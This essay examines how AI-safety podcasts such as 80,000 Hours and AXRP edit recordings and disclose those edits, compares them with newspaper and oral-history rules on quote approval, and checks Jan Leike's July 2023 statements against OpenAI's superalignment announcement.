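Quotes from these guests usually come from edited conversations. The four shows differ in how much they edit a recording before publishing it, and in how much they tell the public about those edits.

### From the recording to the transcript

80,000 Hours has described its editing in the most detail. In the 2022 conversation it published, Harris explains that the audio engineer, Ben Cordell, first removes filler words and false starts. Harris then cuts questions that led nowhere, replies that didn't answer the question, and sometimes a whole section that didn't work.

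Harris cuts far more from some interviews than from others. He removed almost nothing from his two hours with the author Cal Newport, because Newport is such a polished speaker. Other guests have recorded for 10, 12 or 14 hours to make a two-hour episode, so listeners heard between a fifth and a seventh of the conversation. Nobody had ever complained that such an episode jumped around, which Harris took as a compliment.

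These cuts make a better episode, but they remove things a historian would want. Suppose Wiblin asks a leading researcher how people could control superhuman AI, and she replies that she doesn't really have a good answer. Listeners wouldn't miss much if Harris cut the exchange, but a historian would lose evidence that she had no good answer that year. False starts can matter too. A guest who says "five years" and then changes it to "ten" may have misspoken or may be unsure, but listeners to the published episode hear only "ten".

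Harris also moves the most engaging section to the start, even if it happened three hours in. For example, a guest might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% in the first hour, then lower it to 10% in the third because of an objection from Wiblin. If the episode opens with the third hour, listeners hear 10% before 20% and may think the guest became more worried.

Harris would probably catch a case that plain. He finds it much harder to move a section if the speakers refer back to an earlier one, and Wiblin says he can hear that Harris is unhappy on the line whenever they do it. The hosts therefore have a reason to avoid phrases like "as we were talking about earlier", but a later reader would need those phrases to work out the original order.

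The 2022 conversation still contains a few clues to how it was edited. Harris says in his introduction that Capuano could join for only about the first hour, and that she disappears and reappears because he moved sections around. She speaks in the first eight minutes and then not until nearly an hour in, so much of the material in between was probably recorded after she had left. When she returns, Harris mentions Wiblin's advice to put each question to one person, but that advice appears nowhere earlier in the transcript. Wiblin must have given it off the recording, in a passage that Harris cut, or in one that now comes later.

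### What the other three shows disclose

On AXRP's "About" page, Filan names the people who have edited the show since February 2021 and Amber Dawn Ace, who has helped with transcripts since August 2022. He doesn't say what they may cut. Listeners can report a mistake by email or anonymous note and give feedback on individual episodes through a linked form, but Filan gives no policy on corrections. The notes that Quintin Pope added to his transcript are a good model, because readers can see that they are additions.

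AXRP's transcripts stay fairly close to speech. In April 2021 Beth Barnes explained to Filan an idea called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), which is the answer a person would give if they could pass parts of a question to copies of themselves, who could do the same. Barnes introduced the argument that this would produce aligned answers with the words "there's some kind of claim". Those words show that Barnes was describing the argument and wasn't necessarily endorsing it, but an editor could mistake them for filler.

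Even on AXRP, the publication date may not show when an interview took place. Filan published David Rein's interview more than three months after recording it, so anyone who relies on the publication date will date Rein's opinions too late. Filan's introduction to Anthony Aguirre's interview, published in February 2025, named the workshop where they spoke but not the day.

Good transcripts are also expensive. Filan chose to make more episodes of his second podcast, The Filan Cabinet, with less polish. In the comments on his *Podcast with Oli Habryka on LessWrong / Lightcone*, he estimated that a transcript would cost about $270 and take him two to four hours. Another commenter offered to produce one for up to $200, and somebody promised that Lightcone, the organisation Habryka runs, would pay. The transcriber found that a literal version was very hard to read, and that it was difficult to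 remove the repetitions and mumbling without putting words into anyone's mouth.

The Future of Life Institute once published podcast transcripts, including the full text of *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*, hosted by Ariel Conn, on that episode's page. The April 2026 entries in its podcast feed have summaries and chapter times but no transcript, so anyone who wants to quote a guest has to work from the audio. Each of those episodes opens with a preview of about a minute, which is labelled in the chapter list so listeners know it's out of order. The feed's contact details were still the template's "Your Name" and a dummy email address. The institute doesn't explain on the show's "About" page how it edits episodes or corrects mistakes.

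Trazzi doesn't describe how he edits The Inside View either, though he invites listeners to email him. He isn't always the interviewer. In an episode he released in April 2024, Mikita Balesni and Henry Sleight interview Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, so it would be wrong to write that Perez "told Trazzi" something in it. Trazzi promised that a transcript and write-up of the episode would follow on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The Ryan Kidd interview in the Future of Life Institute's episode list is also easy to misattribute, because Nathan Labenz conducted it.

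### Two standards for letting people review their words

Newspapers and oral historians take opposite positions on whether interviewees should approve what they said. On 20 September 2012, The New York Times barred its reporters from letting sources approve quotes, as NPR reported in *New York Times Bans Practice of Allowing Sources to Approve Quotes* (2012). Two months earlier, a Times reporter had revealed that presidential campaigns routinely demanded a veto over quotations. Jill Abramson, the executive editor, said the practice put control over journalism "in the wrong place".

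The memo to staff, which Poynter published in full, told reporters to refuse any interview offered only on condition that the source or a press aide could review, approve or edit the quotations afterwards. Reporters could still talk to a source on background and agree at the end to put parts of the conversation on the record. They could also ask later to use more of a background interview, since the newspaper was then the one making the request. Anyone who wanted an exception had to discuss it with a senior editor.

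Newsrooms disagreed about whether to let sources edit their quotations. The Huffington Post allowed it case by case. The Associated Press refused, and its spokesman told Poynter (2012) that it had declined interviews offered on those terms. Poynter also reported that John Diaz of the San Francisco Chronicle wanted readers at least to know when a campaign had reviewed a quotation.

Wiblin's terms for his guests would look quite ordinary to oral historians, who record people's memories for archives and treat review as good practice. The Oral History Association, in its *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018), strongly recommends that interviewees be able to check the recording or transcript before its release. Interviewees may delete passages, correct mistakes, keep the interview closed until a set date or refuse to release it at all.

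Oral historians may let interviewees review their transcripts, but the Oral History Association's *Oral History Best Practices* (2018) also recommends documenting the whole process in writing, with signatures from everyone involved. Interviewers should describe their affiliations honestly and find people who together can present a variety of views. The association also asks for "challenging and perceptive inquiry" and tells interviewers not to settle for superficial responses, so letting people review the transcript doesn't excuse asking them easy questions.

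The original recording matters most for later readers. The Oral History Association, in *Archiving Oral History* (2019), prioritizes preserving it along with the related documents. National Park Service staff make the interviewee's changes to the transcript, then deposit the transcript and the recording in the service's history collection (National Park Service, 2023). If the interviewee softened a criticism, a researcher may be able to hear the original wording on the recording.

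Oral historians disagree about how much to edit a transcript. The Minnesota Historical Society's guidance allows editors to correct grammar so that nobody looks foolish, while the University of Dayton's *Oral History Resources* page treats the audio as the primary record and forbids changes to the wording. Either approach works if the recording survives.

Like oral historians, 80,000 Hours lets guests review their interviews, prepares carefully and tries to help people explain themselves fully. It has also described its method publicly, which partly meets what Diaz wanted. But a newcomer who opens one episode won't know whether that guest cut anything. None of the four shows seems to have promised to keep its unedited recordings or give researchers access to them. Without those recordings, a researcher can compare the published audio with the transcript to find typing errors, but can't detect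 a passage missing from both.

The podcasts resemble newspapers in that an editor chooses what is interesting enough to publish. 80,000 Hours plainly breaks the Times's rule on approval. AXRP, the Future of Life Institute Podcast and The Inside View haven't published their terms, so they may or may not break it. The Times's concern is less pressing for a podcast, because a guest mostly controls a record of their own opinions, whereas a politician who vetoes a quotation in a news story can weaken a case built on several people's evidence.

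*Handle Interview Edits with Care*, from the American public broadcaster PBS, lets producers condense an interview but forbids them to attach an answer to a different question or build a sentence out of scattered fragments. Harris describes moving whole sections, which keeps each answer with its question. But PBS also tells producers not to make several interviews look like one, which is roughly what Harris does when listeners can't tell that an episode came from several sessions. A note giving the number and dates of the sessions would solve this without making the episode less pleasant to hear.

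Long podcasts have one clear advantage over newspapers, because listeners can at least hear the guest's own words and the question that prompted them. Language Log's *Journalistic quotation accuracy* complains that reporters often print loose paraphrases inside quotation marks, and that corrections are rare even when a recording exists.

### What an episode is good evidence for

A published episode is strong evidence of what someone was willing to argue in public at about that time, in what terms and for what reasons. Guest review strengthens that evidence in one respect, because a guest who could have deleted a sentence but left it in can't easily claim later that it was a slip of the tongue.

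A published episode is weak evidence of what the guest doubted, because listeners can't distinguish a doubt the guest never had from one the guest kept quiet about or cut. Listeners also can't safely infer how confident guests were from how they sound, since Wiblin says that editing makes guests seem incredibly fluent.

Gaps in the list of episodes are just as hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours had no episode on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) in 2021. Harris says he was more interested in the subject than perhaps anyone else there. He had approached possible guests, who asked to wait about a year until their research was further along. A historian looking only at the list might conclude that the hosts didn't care.

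The show is also a poor guide to how the community reacted to events as they happened. Wiblin is suspicious of very topical episodes and wants most episodes to stay interesting for years, though he made an exception for COVID. He also denies that the show speaks for effective altruism, though it is the movement's best-known podcast. Its mix of topics is a very misleading guide to the movement's priorities. He thought about half of effective altruists' donations went to global development, while roughly 10% of his episodes were about it.

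Oral historians don't take even a carefully preserved interview as proof of what happened. The Oral History Association says that people who use interviews should verify factual statements where they can and put excerpts in context. When the person interviewed is an AI researcher, the easiest way to start is to look for something they wrote at about the time of the interview.

### Checking what Jan Leike said in July 2023

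A historian might want to write that in July 2023 Jan Leike thought OpenAI's main method for aligning AI would fail on systems much smarter than people, and that he had no complete replacement.

A historian should first check which words are Leike's. On AXRP, Filan summarized the plan and Leike agreed with "Yeah, basically", so she shouldn't quote the summary as Leike's own words. But Leike did use his own words to explain the weakness of human ratings and to admit that he had no full solution.

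The historian can then compare this with the post in which Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, announced the superalignment team on 5 July. They wrote that OpenAI had no way to steer or control a superintelligent AI, and that techniques relying on human supervision wouldn't work on systems much smarter than people. The two sources agree, so she can safely describe this as Leike's public position. They aren't independent, though, because both come from Leike in the same month, while he was recruiting for the team.

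Reading the post also keeps her from quoting the podcast too selectively. If she used only Leike's admission to Filan, he would sound much gloomier than he was, because he and Sutskever were optimistic that a concentrated effort could solve the problem. The podcast adds reasoning that the post was too short to include, such as why Leike thought an AI researcher could do without long-term goals.

She can't learn from either source whether OpenAI would keep its promise of computing power. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, but he didn't say when the disagreement began. It may have started after he spoke to Filan, or he may already have had doubts that he couldn't comfortably share on a podcast while he was hiring for the team.
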